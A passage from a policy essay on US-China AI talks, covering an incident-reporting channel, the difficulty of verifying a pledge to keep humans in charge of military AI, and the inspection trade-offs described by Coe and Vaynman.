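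The channel therefore suits accidents better than suspected breaches. A government has a reason to report its own accident if others might otherwise mistake it for an attack, but it has no such reason to report that it has broken a promise.

Staffing is another weakness of the incident channel. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue, in September, took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). If the same officials run the incident channel, a tariff dispute could close it. Officials may also not know which line to use. If a software fault caused a Chinese drone to collide with an American ship, the collision would be an AI incident, a naval encounter and possibly a military crisis, each handled by different officials. Having several lines helps if one fails, but only if the people who answer them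 give the same account.

The two governments also have no shared terms yet. An executive order of June 2026 created an American test to identify the models with the most dangerous hacking abilities, and Asia Society notes that the benchmark is to be classified. American officials could hardly give China an incident-reporting threshold that they keep secret from their own public. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests "selective sharing" as a way round this. The two sides would start by sharing limited information about a few worrying incidents, some of it already public, and work out more detailed rules as they went along.

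A channel that officials used every month for small matters would also be more likely to work in an emergency. The governments could send test messages on a fixed schedule, as the hotline's operators did, and agree on a time limit for the first reply. Even a reply that says only "we have received this and are looking into it" would be better than no reply. None of this would force Beijing to answer, but it would make clear that any silence was deliberate.

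### The pledge on human involvement

The Shenzhen pledge on military AI comes with even less detail. A week after Bessent described it, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Reuters paraphrased Bessent as saying the agreement required "other safeguards", but his quoted remarks do not identify any.

The pledge would be hard to verify even with an agreed text. A missile that an officer launches looks the same from outside as one that software launches. Unusual speed can be a clue, because if a battery fires half a second after a target appears, nobody can have considered that particular shot. But someone may have authorised it to fire at anything approaching the ship. A slow response does not show that a person made the decision, because a programmer can add a delay. Records of who pressed which button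 are easy to forge. A change of settings could also switch many weapons between requiring approval and firing without it, so an inspection would not show which setting a commander used months later.

Commanders would also have a strong reason to change it. An enemy will try to jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that must wait for permission is useless while its link is jammed. The temptation to break the pledge is greatest in a war, when neither side would admit inspectors.

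The governments do not use the same terms either. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that one feature of an unacceptable autonomous weapon was that nobody could stop it once it had started, so a weapon with an off switch would not meet that definition. Both armed forces could therefore deploy similar systems and say that humans were involved.

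An unverified pledge to keep a person involved in decisions to attack could make an accident more dangerous. Suppose a software error causes a Chinese drone to attack an American ship. Without the pledge, American officers might suspect a malfunction. If they believe that China always has a person involved, they have more reason to conclude that someone ordered the attack. The pledge lowers the risk if both sides keep it, but raises it if one side fails to carry it out while the other relies on it.

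Some modest steps would help. The two militaries could exchange their written rules on autonomous weapons, describe how an operator stops one, and agree to say quickly whether a particular attack was a mistake. The official dialogue on military uses of AI that Camp and Bachman proposed in 2025 would be a natural place for this. It would produce explanations rather than verification, but in an accident, an explanation within an hour may matter most.

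### When inspection itself looks like a threat

States often refuse the stronger inspections that might resolve these doubts. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each will agree only if it can see that the other is complying. Inspections that show this may also reveal where a country's forces are, how they work and where they are weak, which would help a rival to attack. If one side needs more access to verify compliance than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even if both are honest.

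Suppose Washington wants at least a 60% chance of catching a breach within a year, and the agreement is worth 10 units to Beijing. Each visit with full access has a 20% chance of exposing a breach and reveals secrets, which harms Beijing by 3 units. Washington needs five visits, which would give it a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) but harm Beijing by 15 units, more than the agreement is worth. Beijing could accept at most three visits, which would give Washington only a 49% chance, so no number of visits is acceptable to both.

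Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows that the fear can be well founded. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had been hiding things from the inspectors, but it was also right that some of the information could help its enemies.

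The usual reply is that inspectors can learn what they need without seeing everything. Under the managed access rules of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. Inspectors can also take measurements limited to what they need to check. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American teams counted the neutrons from a closed Soviet missile canister. The count could distinguish a permitted missile with one warhead from a banned one with three without revealing either design.

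Suppose, in the example, that a visit with managed access has a 15% chance of exposing a breach and does Beijing 1 unit of harm. Six visits would give Washington a 62% chance of exposing a breach and do 6 units of harm, and both sides could sign. But if the restrictions cut the chance to 5% per visit, Washington would need 18 visits for a similar chance, which would do 18 units of harm, and the deal would fail again. Managed access helps only if it reduces the harm from each visit proportionally more than it reduces the chance of exposing a breach.

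Narrow measurements work well for counting chips, because a count of H200s in a civilian building reveals little that satellites and sales records do not. Finding out what a customer uses the chips for requires access to contracts, logins or training data, and hiding those from inspectors would also hide the breach. The pledge on human involvement is the hardest case, because the evidence is in the command systems that each military most wants to protect. An inspector who could confirm that an officer must approve a launch would probably also learn how to delay or block that approval.

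Managed access has a political weakness too. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but no government used that right in the treaty's first 25 years. A demand amounts to an accusation, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the government that asked for it, as the search of the *Yinhe* did. Routine and random visits avoid much of this problem, which is a good reason to include them in an agreement from the start.

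### What the talks should attempt

American specialists disagree about how much of this the new dialogue should take on. McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, is the most ambitious. As quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, does not expect arms control, but thinks the talks could create a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking, model theft and "autonomous military escalation".

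In a Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander say they think both ask too much. They propose a technical exchange in which neither side would give anything up in return for the other's action. They point out that Biden and Xi each favoured human control of nuclear launches for their own reasons, so neither country's policy depended on the other's. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had built some trust. For emergencies, they suggest only that each government might promise to contact the other outside the regular meetings.

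Lonergan also rules out arms control for now, and judges the talks by whether they make an accidental clash less likely. Useful meetings alone wouldn't meet that test, since China could attend every session and still refuse a call in a crisis. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, advised caution in China Daily because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control talks would need. At the same Brookings event, Sheehan hoped that the November round would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible.

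Asia Society blames both sides' institutions for what went wrong in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander also disagree with this, saying that the Americans did send technical experts but the Chinese sent political officials, so the discussion drifted into trade. If they are right, Washington could solve half the problem by sending more senior people. If Asia Society is right, the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" until the institutions change.

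McGuire's proposal faces the most serious difficulty. A constraint on AI development is worth little to either side unless it can verify the other's compliance, and the methods for doing so are mostly untested outside laboratories. Triolo's red lines are more realistic where the victim can see a breach, as was the case at sea. An attack on a power company would be visible in this way, but "autonomous military escalation" would not, for the same reasons as a breach of the Shenzhen pledge. The Brookings plan could begin at once, but comparing test methods would do little to help an officer determine whether a drone attack was deliberate. A small crisis channel alongside the technical exchange would need few resources and would not require the trust that MacCarthy and Schonander want to build first.

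There is more agreement on chips. McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the AI dialogue. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if China only wants to trade safety measures for looser controls, because a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will not carry them out properly. The argument is sound for safety work, but excluding export controls leaves officials nowhere to discuss a suspected breach in Guizhou. They could raise it in the trade talks, but negotiators there might be tempted to drop it in return for concessions on soybeans or tariffs. A separate commission that met in private, like the one of 1972, would be better. It would include export-control officials and engineers from both countries and have no power to bargain over anything else.
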